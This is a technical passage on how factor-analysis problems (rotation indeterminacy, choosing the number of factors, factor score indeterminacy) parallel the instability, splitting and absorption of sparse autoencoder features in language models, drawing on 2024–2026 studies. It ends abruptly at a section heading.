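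Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

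A cosine of 0.7 is far beyond chance in 768 dimensions, but it is a loose definition of "the same feature" because it allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. In the example with two verbal and two mathematical tests, the loadings of Spearman's general factor and Thurstone's verbal factor have a cosine of 0.92, so the two would count as the same factor under this rule. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowers the stable share and raises the unstable share for every kind of SAE they tried.

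The kind of SAE also matters. The table gives their results for four designs with similar numbers of active latents.

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of strengths | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained to work at several values of k | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
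| A learned cut-off for each latent | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

The most stable design reconstructs the activations least accurately. Longer training improves stability only up to a point. After ten billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable. Researchers disagree about how the designs rank on stability. Paulo and Belrose found penalty-based SAEs more stable than TopK, but in a 2025 study Song and colleagues found the reverse in their own settings.

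Unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token. The descriptions of unstable latents were also more superficial. A typical unstable latent responded to "Tor" at the start of a word, and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy from the descriptions alone.

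This is reassuring for anyone who wants a general inventory of a model's features, but less so for someone looking for a rare feature, because the tests average over ordinary text. A latent that mattered only when a model was lying could be both unstable and important without affecting these averages.

The last comparison used an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still received descriptions that scored well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a similar result, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something in the model, and the latent's reappearance across seeds is better evidence.

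### Stable subspaces with unstable axes

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but as a group they occupied much the same region each time. The main axes of that region in one SAE also described the unstable latents of the other SAEs well. The shared region is large, however. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of the unstable latents effectively spread over 59 to 65 per cent of the full number of dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. For GPT-2, 59 to 65 per cent is about 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions.

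This pattern is what rotation indeterminacy would produce if it affected only part of the dictionary. Let the columns of V be axes that span the shared subspace, and let a be the position of an input within it. Then for any rotation Q,

(VQ)(Qᵀa) = Va

which is the identity that left factor loadings undetermined. Sparsity can choose between V and VQ if the inputs form streaks inside the subspace, since the best axes then run along the streaks. If the inputs fill the subspace evenly, like the points in Thurstone's circle, many sets of directions rebuild them about equally well with the same number of active latents. The random start then decides which set the training reaches.

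Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this can happen on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost every time, while the latents for the other twenty had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. When several of the twenty are active together, the data contain only their sum, which is a point in the plane that any two non-parallel directions can describe.

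The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the mechanism explains every unstable latent in GPT-2. Where the mechanism does apply, a researcher can report the subspace with some confidence but should not name the individual latents inside it.

### The remedies of 2026

Nelson and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity from the SAE itself. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and the same strengths, apart from order and sign. They made three changes to the TopK design:

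- Latents may have negative strengths, so the dictionary does not need separate entries for a direction and its opposite.
- A penalty pushes directions that are likely to be active together towards right angles, which approximates restricted isometry on the inputs that actually occur.
- The encoder works in several steps and corrects its first guess.

Nelson and colleagues proved that SAEs of this general form are nearly identifiable if they reconstruct the data closely, their dictionaries satisfy the approximate condition, and the features occur in varied enough combinations. On artificial data, the three changes raised the overlap between the sets of latents that two runs activated for the same input from 0.11, for an ordinary TopK SAE, to 0.997. On activations from Pythia 160M, however, the ordinary SAE had an overlap of 0.40 and the version with all three changes had 0.38. Allowing negative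 strengths and changing nothing else gave the best result, 0.63. Nelson and colleagues attribute the full version's poor result to the difficulty of the optimisation. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sparse sums of fixed directions.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best sparse strengths for each input, and alternates this search with updates to the dictionary. After directions from different runs were matched, their cosine similarity averaged 0.84 across two vision models and two language models, and the correlation between their strengths averaged 0.78. These figures are 18 and 36 per cent higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 2 and 13 per cent higher than the best SAE on each measure. The method is slower to train than SAEs, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on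 small models.

Their experiments also showed that consistency scores can be misleading. Without a penalty on near-identical directions, the method's dictionaries scored slightly higher on consistency, but the one for Pythia 160M contained about 3,200 duplicates.

A cheaper remedy concerns the relation between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column. If an activation consists of a latent's direction multiplied by some strength, the encoder should read off exactly that strength, which requires the inner product of the row and the column to be 1. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, build it into every latent by computing each encoder row as

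e = a + ((1 − a·v) / ‖v‖²) v

where v is the decoder column and a is a vector that training can adjust freely. In a TopK SAE with 65,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 2B, this made the dictionaries from different seeds more alike throughout training. It also nearly eliminated latents that never become active. The evidence comes from Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues left the training objective unchanged and pooled latents from several SAEs trained in separate runs. They dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Factor analysts would find this approach natural, but it multiplies the compute needed by the number of SAEs in the pool.

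Archetypal SAEs, an earlier remedy that Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, turned out not to work. They require every direction to be a weighted average of typical activations, which a clustering algorithm selects beforehand. Different runs gave very similar dictionaries, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run also started with the same dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before any training.

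Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal SAEs different starting dictionaries and measured the average distance between the dictionaries of two runs (0 means identical directions). This distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts it fell to 0.17. In a separate test, they gave an ordinary SAE the shared starting point, and it became more stable than the archetypal one. Agreement at the end of training is therefore evidence about the data only if the runs started from different dictionaries.

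They also found a problem with the measure. Activations often have a large average that all inputs share, so directions that lie close to the data all point roughly the same way and have high cosines whatever they represent. The average cosine between pairs of typical activations in Pythia 160M was 0.36 before subtracting the shared average and 0.002 afterwards.

### Reproducible and still wrong

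If true axes exist and two runs give different axes, at least one run has failed to find the true ones. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two runs can make the same mistake. For example, when factors take two values equally often, varimax always picks axes that mix them, and a larger sample only makes the result more consistent.

Sparsity has a similar bias. If all the French texts in a data set are legal documents and all the legal documents are in French, the features *French* and *legal* are always active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two such features. Sparsity favors merging them. If their directions are at right angles and both have a strength of 1, two separate latents add 2 to the sparsity penalty, while one latent halfway between them adds 1.41. In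 a TopK SAE, merging frees a place for another latent. Training with different seeds would probably produce the same "French legal text" latent each time, so it would look stable. The merging would become apparent only on text with one feature and not the other, such as a French poem.

Choi and colleagues provide the best evidence that agreement between runs is still informative. In artificial data with known features, the methods whose runs agreed most also recovered those features most accurately, with correlations of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. But the features in those data were sparse, separate directions, so a method that assumed this already had the right model. Choi and colleagues say that consistency does not establish that a method has recovered the true features.

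Retraining a sparse autoencoder on new data is a better test than retraining it with new seeds. For example, a researcher can train on texts in which language and subject vary independently and check whether a latent for French still appears. Using more seeds on the original data can't replace this test.

### Rotation between models

So far only the SAE has varied, not the language model. A different kind of rotation can arise between language models trained separately. Rotating every vector in a model's residual stream, and adjusting all the weights that read from it or write to it to match, would leave the outputs unchanged, apart from details of normalisation. Two models could therefore represent the same concepts in the same geometric arrangement but in coordinates rotated relative to each other.

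McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia 70M that differed in their random seeds. An SAE trained on one copy usually failed on the others. In most layers its reconstructions explained less than none of the variance, which means that always guessing the average activation would have been more accurate. McCann then ran the same text through two copies and calculated the single rotation R that brought their activations A₁ and A₂ closest together:

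R = the orthogonal matrix that minimises ‖A₂R − A₁‖

Psychometricians call this a Procrustes rotation and use it to align one table of loadings with another. After the rotation, the borrowed SAE explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance.

That reconstruction score is too easy to achieve to prove that the copies share their features. In a tiny transformer that McCann studied alongside Pythia, random noise with the same averages and covariances as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that lined up only the covariances could thus score well without matching any individual feature. The correlation between a latent's strengths in the two copies is more informative. On average, it rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. The copies evidently have something in common, but much of the detail does not match.

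McCann also argues that the rotations are indistinguishable from random ones, which is difficult to reconcile with another of his results. SAEs trained separately on the different copies had decoder directions that matched closely, with an average best cosine above 0.9. If the copies' coordinates were randomly rotated, the best match for a typical direction should have a cosine below 0.2. SAEs that started from the same random numbers and moved little during training would also match closely, much as the archetypal SAEs did.

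Either way, a direction found in one model should not be copied unchanged into another. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a plainer account of the same work, McCann predicts that rotating a steering vector first would improve its effect in the new model. He notes that nobody has tried the alignment on models with more than ten billion parameters.

Even a perfect alignment between two models would not determine the axes within either one. It maps directions in one model to directions in the other, and if a subspace has no preferred axes in the first model, the corresponding subspace has none in the second.

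### Local subspaces instead of single directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, accept the indeterminacy and apply factor analysis itself to activations. Their method, a *mixture of factor analysers*, divides the activation space into regions and fits a separate factor model in each. For an activation in region k,

h = μₖ + Fₖx + e

where μₖ is the centre of the region and the rest is the ordinary factor model, with loadings Fₖ that belong to that region. The factors are uncorrelated and Gaussian, so rotating Fₖ changes nothing. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the region's subspace, and not any single direction in it, as the thing to interpret.

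They trained mixtures with up to 32,000 regions and ten factors per region on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One region in Llama covered genres of film and fiction. Moving an activation towards its centre made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Three of its axes promoted words about fantasy, television and detective stories respectively. These labels are illustrations at most, because another set of axes in the same subspace would fit the data equally well and might suggest other labels.

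To test whether the regions affect the model's computation, Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark that replaces part of one activation, selected using labelled examples, with the corresponding part of another. If that part encodes a city's continent, for example, the model's answer should change to match. On Gemma, the mixture scored 86 per cent for continents, against 72 for SAEs and 84 for a leading method that learns its directions from labels. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, it scored 80 per cent, against 65 for SAEs and 92 for the label-based method. When Shafran and colleagues used only the centres of the regions, the continent score stayed the same but the multiple-choice score fell to 39 per cent, so the local subspaces held information that the centres lacked. But on the multiple-choice task in Llama, the mixture did slightly worse than PCA.

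The mixture also beat SAEs at steering in most settings, and on Gemma its median score was about twice as high. Those experiments only moved activations towards the centres, so they provide little evidence about the subspaces. Prompting and a method trained on labelled examples steered better than either.

Using regions instead of single axes still leaves some arbitrary choices, such as the number of regions. More regions generally meant narrower ones, and in Gemma many of them centred on a particular word. The regions also start from the output of a clustering algorithm, as the archetypal dictionaries did, so a fair replication would need to give each run different starting clusters.

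## How many factors, how many features

Before rotating any factors, an analyst has to decide how many to keep. Keeping too few merges separate abilities into one factor, while keeping too many means some of the factors describe chance patterns in the sample. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders make a similar decision when they set the dictionary size, but their options range from a few hundred latents to more than a hundred thousand.

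### Rules for counting factors

Most rules start from the *eigenvalues* of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of the principal components. For p tests, the eigenvalues add up to p because each rescaled test has a variance of 1. The best-known rule, Kaiser's rule, keeps one factor for every eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should account for at least as much variance as a single test. For Spearman's four subjects, the first eigenvalue is 3.16 and the other three add up to 0.84, so the rule keeps one factor.

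The mathematics behind the rule supports less than its users often assume, because Guttman proved in 1954 only that, if the factor model holds exactly in the population, the number of eigenvalues above 1 is a *lower bound* on the number of factors. In the discussion of rotation, two factors generate the correlations among the two verbal and two mathematical tests, but the eigenvalues are 2.38, 0.78, 0.42 and 0.42, so the rule finds only one. In real samples, the rule sometimes keeps too few factors and sometimes too many, as shown by studies that Preacher and MacCallum (2003) cite in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*.

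Cattell's *scree plot*, from 1966, shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst keeps the factors that come before the last large drop. Several studies found this method accurate most of the time, but two people looking at the same plot can disagree about where that drop is.

Horn's *parallel analysis*, from 1965, replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with a comparison:

1. Generate random, uncorrelated scores for the same number of people and tests.
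2. Compute the eigenvalues of the random scores, and average them over many repetitions.
3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random one, the second with the second, and so on, and stop at the first real eigenvalue that isn't larger.

Analysts who estimate the model by maximum likelihood can also fit it with one factor, then two, then three, and run a chi-square test of fit on each version. With a large enough sample, the test rejects almost any simple model, so they usually also check measures of fit that tolerate small errors.

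The choice of rule can change the number of factors. In a set of 24 ability tests that 145 Illinois schoolchildren took in the 1930s, the fifth eigenvalue is 1.014, so Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, gives five. Preacher and MacCallum found that the scree plot and parallel analysis both gave four factors, which matched verbal ability, numerical speed, spatial ability and memory. The fifth component mixed memory and spatial tests.

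### Eigenvalues from pure noise

For activations, a noise baseline is far more important than it is for 24 tests. Suppose a researcher records 2,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each, and the coordinates are independent of one another with a variance of 1. In the population every eigenvalue is exactly 1. In the sample, random-matrix theory puts the largest one near

(1 + √(p/n))² = (1 + √(4096/2000))² ≈ 5.9

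where p is the number of coordinates and n the number of inputs. Nearly 1,400 of the eigenvalues exceed 1, so Kaiser's rule would report nearly 1,400 factors in data that contain none. With fewer inputs than coordinates, at most 2,000 eigenvalues can differ from zero, but they still have to add up to about 4,096. Collecting 40,000 inputs would bring the largest noise eigenvalue down to about 1.7.

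An eigenvalue above the baseline shows that some coordinates are correlated, but not what the component means. A real factor can still have an eigenvalue below the baseline. With 2,000 inputs, a factor whose population eigenvalue is below 1 + √(p/n), or about 2.4, does not stand out from the noise. The formula assumes independent inputs, but tokens from the same text resemble one another. 2,000 such tokens therefore carry less information than 2,000 separate texts, and the right baseline is probably higher.

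### Tom Swift's metal boxes

A component can pass every test against noise and still describe the data poorly. Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, demonstrated this with artificial data whose structure he knew. In his fictional example, Tom Swift works for a metals company that wants a short scheme for classifying the 63 rectangular metal boxes it has received. Swift's staff record 11 properties of each box. Five of these (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) determine the other six (volume, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length and internal diagonal) through addition and multiplication.

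Armstrong chose the dimensions from small random integers, with each box at least as wide as it was thick and at least as long as it was wide. He used nine real metals, with seven boxes of each.

Swift ran PCA, kept the components with eigenvalues above 1, rotated them while keeping them at right angles, and interpreted only loadings above 0.70. The three resulting components explained 90.7 per cent of the variance, and he named them compactness, intensity and shortness. Compactness combined thickness, width, volume, weight, surface area and edge length, and intensity combined density and cost per pound.

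Thickness, width and length separated when Swift kept a fourth component, which had an eigenvalue of only 0.55. Armstrong's readers knew the geometry, so they could see that this was better, but Swift had no theory to judge it by. He then added nine properties of the metals, such as hardness and melting point, and got five components that explained almost 90 per cent of the variance. He called them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

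Armstrong concluded that factor analysis is better for evaluating a theory than for producing one. Otherwise, he wrote, "the world will soon be overrun by hypotheses". Preacher and MacCallum replied that Swift had merely used the method badly, in six ways:

- He used PCA instead of factor analysis, although he wanted to explain correlations.
- He relied on Kaiser's rule.
- He forced the components to be uncorrelated, although Armstrong's way of choosing the dimensions makes them correlate. In 10,000 simulated boxes, thickness and width correlated 0.60.
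- He ignored every loading below an arbitrary cut-off.
- He had only one measurement of cost per pound, and a common factor has to affect at least two.
- He included volume and other products of the dimensions, which are not linear functions of any factors.

Armstrong's data were no longer available, so Preacher and MacCallum used a correlation matrix that Ledyard Tucker had reconstructed from the published description. Using Swift's methods on it, they found almost the same three components. They then used factor analysis and allowed the factors to correlate. Both the scree plot and parallel analysis indicated four factors. The table shows where each of the five original variables had its largest loading, ignoring signs. Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.

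| Original variable | Swift's three components | Swift's four components | Corrected analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | Compactness (0.94) | Thickness (0.96) | Thickness (1.06) |
| Width | Compactness (0.74) | Width (0.90) | Width (1.02) |
| Length | Shortness (0.95) | Length (0.99) | Length (1.06) |
| Density | Intensity (0.96) | Intensity (0.96) | Density and cost (1.00) |
| Cost per pound | Intensity (0.92) | Intensity (0.93) | Density and cost (0.75) |

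Five variables had generated the data, but the corrected analysis recovered four factors. Preacher and MacCallum dropped a fifth because it had only weak loadings. A better counting rule would not have helped, because no other measurement depended on price, and the nine metals supplied only nine combinations of density and price. A dataset can therefore have more underlying causes than factor analysis can recover from it.

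The reply refutes Armstrong's broader claim that the method had failed, but his point about explained variance still holds. In the reconstructed data, the fourth component adds only about 5 percentage points to the variance explained, yet without it Swift cannot tell width from thickness. A high total therefore does not show that an analyst has found the right variables, since a component that adds little to it can still matter a great deal.

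Armstrong also has a point in advising researchers to use prior theory to write down the number and kind of factors they expect before looking at the results. Preacher and MacCallum chose four factors over five partly because four were easier to interpret, and that judgement is much safer to make about boxes than about minds or neural networks.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have no equivalent of Kaiser's rule, and a scree plot would not help much either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. The reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 2.22, 1.89, 1.63, 1.46, 1.33, 1.21 and 1.14. The improvements shrink gradually, with no sharp drop to indicate where to stop.

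Larger dictionaries also change the latents that smaller ones found. In *feature splitting*, several specific latents replace one general latent. Leask and colleagues describe work from 2023 in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting can be harmless, since a researcher who finds all the pieces can recombine them.

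*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied latents for the first letter of a word in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. For the word "short", one latent that combines both directions adds less to the penalty than two separate latents, and the same reduction would merge *French* and *legal*. But many other words start with S, so the SAE also keeps a latent for S, which stays off for "short".

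Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one feature occurred only with a second, more general feature, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

They also checked that Gemma used the absorbed information. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S when naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. So Gemma was using the information that "short" starts with S, and anyone who monitored only the "starts with S" latent would have missed it.

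Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds that Google had published, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The thresholds for detecting it were chosen by inspection, but the measure probably understates the problem because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive. A latent for deception could similarly fail to activate on one particular kind of lie, even if the texts that activate it most strongly all look right.

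### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

To find out what a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call *stitching*. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's error, it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and its reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new latent has to replace an old one.

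Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, a latent counted as *novel* if its cosine with every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and as a *reconstruction* latent otherwise. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with the nearest latents in the 768-latent SAE was only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 per cent. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, and for Gemma they had to lower it to 0.4.

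Novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete. Large dictionaries have a different problem, because many of their latents are combinations of simpler ones. With three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, using two at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". This is sparser because it uses only one latent at a time, but it adds no information.

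Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE instead of on activations. It used 2,304 meta-latents to describe 49,152 latents, combining about four for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. GPT-4o-mini, given only a description of a latent's components, picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions.

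### Nested dictionaries and description length

One remedy is to train several sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a single dictionary of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct each activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. Training minimised the sum of the errors,

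Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. This discourages absorption. If a general latent among the first 2,048 turned itself off for "short", and the latent for "short" came later in the dictionary, the smallest reconstruction would suffer.

With about 40 active latents per token, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of the same type. It also needed an average of only one latent per first letter, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. But it explained less variance, 70 per cent against 72. A researcher who chose between them by explained variance would have made Swift's mistake and picked the ordinary SAE, despite its higher absorption rate.

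Training took about 50 per cent longer, and the researcher still has to choose the five sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs find the same features.

Another approach chooses the size by *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else using the dictionary. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) had already proposed this for sparse models in general, and Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs. If k of m latents are active and each strength takes B bits, an activation takes at most about

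k(B + log₂ m)

bits, because the sender also has to specify which latents are active. A larger dictionary may reduce k, but it makes each active latent more expensive to identify.

For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 coordinates directly, at the same precision, would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active latent, but sending it would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 for this last figure, apparently because they multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The comparison unfairly favours the SAE, because its reconstruction loses 7 per cent of the variance.

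Description length also gives a criterion for when to add a latent for a combination of features. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together on 1 per cent. Recording which latents are active takes 0.94 bits per input with one latent for each feature, and 0.95 with a third latent that is active in place of the other two when A and B occur together. If A and B occur together on 9 per cent of inputs, the third latent reduces the description length from 0.94 bits to 0.60. Minimising the number of active latents would favour adding the third latent in both cases.

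Ayonrinde and colleagues used the method to choose a dictionary only for images of handwritten digits. The shortest description used latents that resembled pen strokes. Larger dictionaries memorised whole digits, and smaller ones broke them into fragments. The result depends on how much reconstruction error the researcher accepts, so the choice still requires judgement. It is an open question whether the method would select useful dictionaries for language models.

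### A true number or a useful one

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and that researchers should try several sizes and choose one that suits their task. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case for a true number of features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, that the directions of any small set of these features are close enough to independent, and that the features occur in varied enough combinations. They prove that, under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active features, and any dictionary shorter than the true list needs at least 2K for some inputs.

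They also prove that, under suitable conditions, an SAE that is too small still finds the most common true features, as long as it has the right number of active latents. Many latents should therefore reappear in larger dictionaries. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in each of the five larger sizes, with a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with a median of 1 per cent for PCA.

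Their theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will return in still larger dictionaries. In the 512-latent SAE, one latent responded to 96 per cent of the inputs beginning with "ab" and to nearly all of those beginning with "as", so it covered the letter A in general. At 2,048 latents, the best latent for A responded to only 24 per cent of the "ab" inputs and 39 per cent of the "as" inputs. At 131,072 latents, the figures rose again to 95 and 98 per cent.

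This dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. Splitting may thus result mainly from allowing too few active latents, which would weaken Leask and colleagues' case. Their GPT-2 SAEs had between 35 and 44 active latents per token at every size, so the larger ones may have combined features like "scientist" and "German" because they had too few active latents to represent them separately. Chanin and colleagues, however, found that changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate absorption. Nobody has yet repeated Peng and colleagues' tests on the residual stream, where Chanin and colleagues worked.

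Even if the theory is right, it does not specify how many features there are. Peng and colleagues expect the true list to be very long but do not estimate its length. The persistence they found is evidence that common features do not depend much on dictionary size, but it is little evidence about rare ones. It could also arise because large and small SAEs pick up the same frequent patterns in text, whether or not the model has a fixed list of features.

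For now, it is more practical to choose a dictionary size to suit the purpose. When Leask and colleagues used single latents to classify texts in eight data sets, the relation between dictionary size and accuracy varied across the data sets. But a dictionary chosen for a purpose may still serve it badly. A latent that misses "short" is a bad detector of words starting with S, whatever the dictionary's size, and a researcher can discover this only by testing it on labelled examples, including some unlike those used to name the latent. On the first-letter task, a linear probe did better than the latents of every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tried.

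## Loadings, scores and probe weights

Even if an analyst has the right number of factors, the right axes and the exact loadings for the whole population, the data do not determine the pupils' factor scores. Psychometricians call this problem *factor score indeterminacy*, and testing more pupils does not solve it. It differs from the rotation problem because it arises even with a single factor.

The model y = Fx + e doesn't uniquely determine a pupil's factor scores, because it gives only p equations for each pupil, one per test. The unknowns are the m factor scores and the p unique parts, so they always outnumber the equations by m.

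### Two valid versions of one ability

Steiger gives a recipe for building scores that satisfy the model exactly. For uncorrelated factors it is

x = FᵀΣ⁻¹y + Qs

The first term is the best linear estimate of the factors from the tests. The second term is arbitrary, because s can be any set of variables with variance 1 that do not correlate with the tests or with one another. The matrix Q must satisfy QQᵀ = I − FᵀΣ⁻¹F, which brings each factor's variance up to 1.

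With one factor and four tests that each have a loading of 0.7, this becomes

x = 0.283(y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄) + 0.454s

The tests predict 79 per cent of the factor's variance (R², the factor's squared multiple correlation with the tests). The other 21 per cent comes from s, which could be random numbers from a computer. The resulting x still correlates 0.7 with every test, and the correlations between the tests disappear when x is held constant, so x meets all the model's requirements for a general ability.

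Replacing s by −s gives a second version that fits equally well. A boy who is one standard deviation above average on all four tests and whose value of s is 1 has an ability of 1.59 in the first version and 0.68 in the second. If shoe size were uncorrelated with the tests, the analyst could even use it as s, and the "ability" would correlate 0.45 with shoe size.

In 1955 Louis Guttman worked out how far apart two valid versions of a factor can be. Both contain the same estimate, with variance R², and at worst their arbitrary parts, with variance 1 − R², are exact opposites. Their correlation is then

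R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1

For p tests that all have loading λ, R² = pλ²/(1 − λ² + pλ²). With loadings of 0.7, the lowest possible correlation between two versions of the factor is 0.59 for four tests and 0.95 for forty. For Spearman's four school subjects it is about 0.88, mainly because classics has a high loading. For four tests with loadings of 0.4 it is −0.14, so a pupil who is high on one version could well be low on the other.

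Simple structure can lower the bound. If the forty tests divide evenly among ten uncorrelated factors, each factor has only four tests and the bound falls back to 0.59. The same problem affects factors that explain correlations among other factors. In the discussion of rotation, verbal and mathematical ability correlated 0.69, which a general ability could explain. Even if both abilities were known perfectly, two valid versions of the general ability could correlate as little as 0.63.

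### A dispute that began in 1928

The American mathematician E. B. Wilson raised the problem in a 1928 review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man*. According to the history in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, Wilson pointed out that several different constructed variables could serve as Spearman's general factor. In the 1930s H. T. H. Piaggio split the factor into determinate and indeterminate parts, and showed that the indeterminate part vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit.

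Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels*, describes how psychologists largely forgot the early debate while factor analysis with several factors became popular, and how researchers in the 1970s repeated many of its arguments. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, complains that few textbooks mention the problem and that many researchers have still never heard of it.

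One defence of factor scores builds on Piaggio's result. Its premise is that the available tests are a sample from an infinite domain of tests with the same factors, and that the full domain would determine the scores. Steiger calls this circular, because nobody can say which unseen tests belong to the domain without already knowing what the factor is. The psychometrician Stanley Mulaik suggested adding tests in a series of studies and checking that the factors stay the same. Steiger replied that the largest study so far still has its own bound, which the formula gives.

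David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty. He treated a pupil's factor score as a random quantity whose distribution is narrowed by the tests, and he thought an analyst should report the spread that remains. In the four-test example, the analyst would report an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.45.

This is good advice for anyone ranking pupils, but the estimates are still not factor scores. In the example, their variance is 0.79, but under the model it should be 1. Subtracting 0.7 times the estimate from each test leaves remainders that correlate −0.25 with one another, when they should be uncorrelated. A margin of error also doesn't show whether the part of the factor that the estimates miss has anything to do with ability, which was Wilson's problem.

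### Probe scores are determinate

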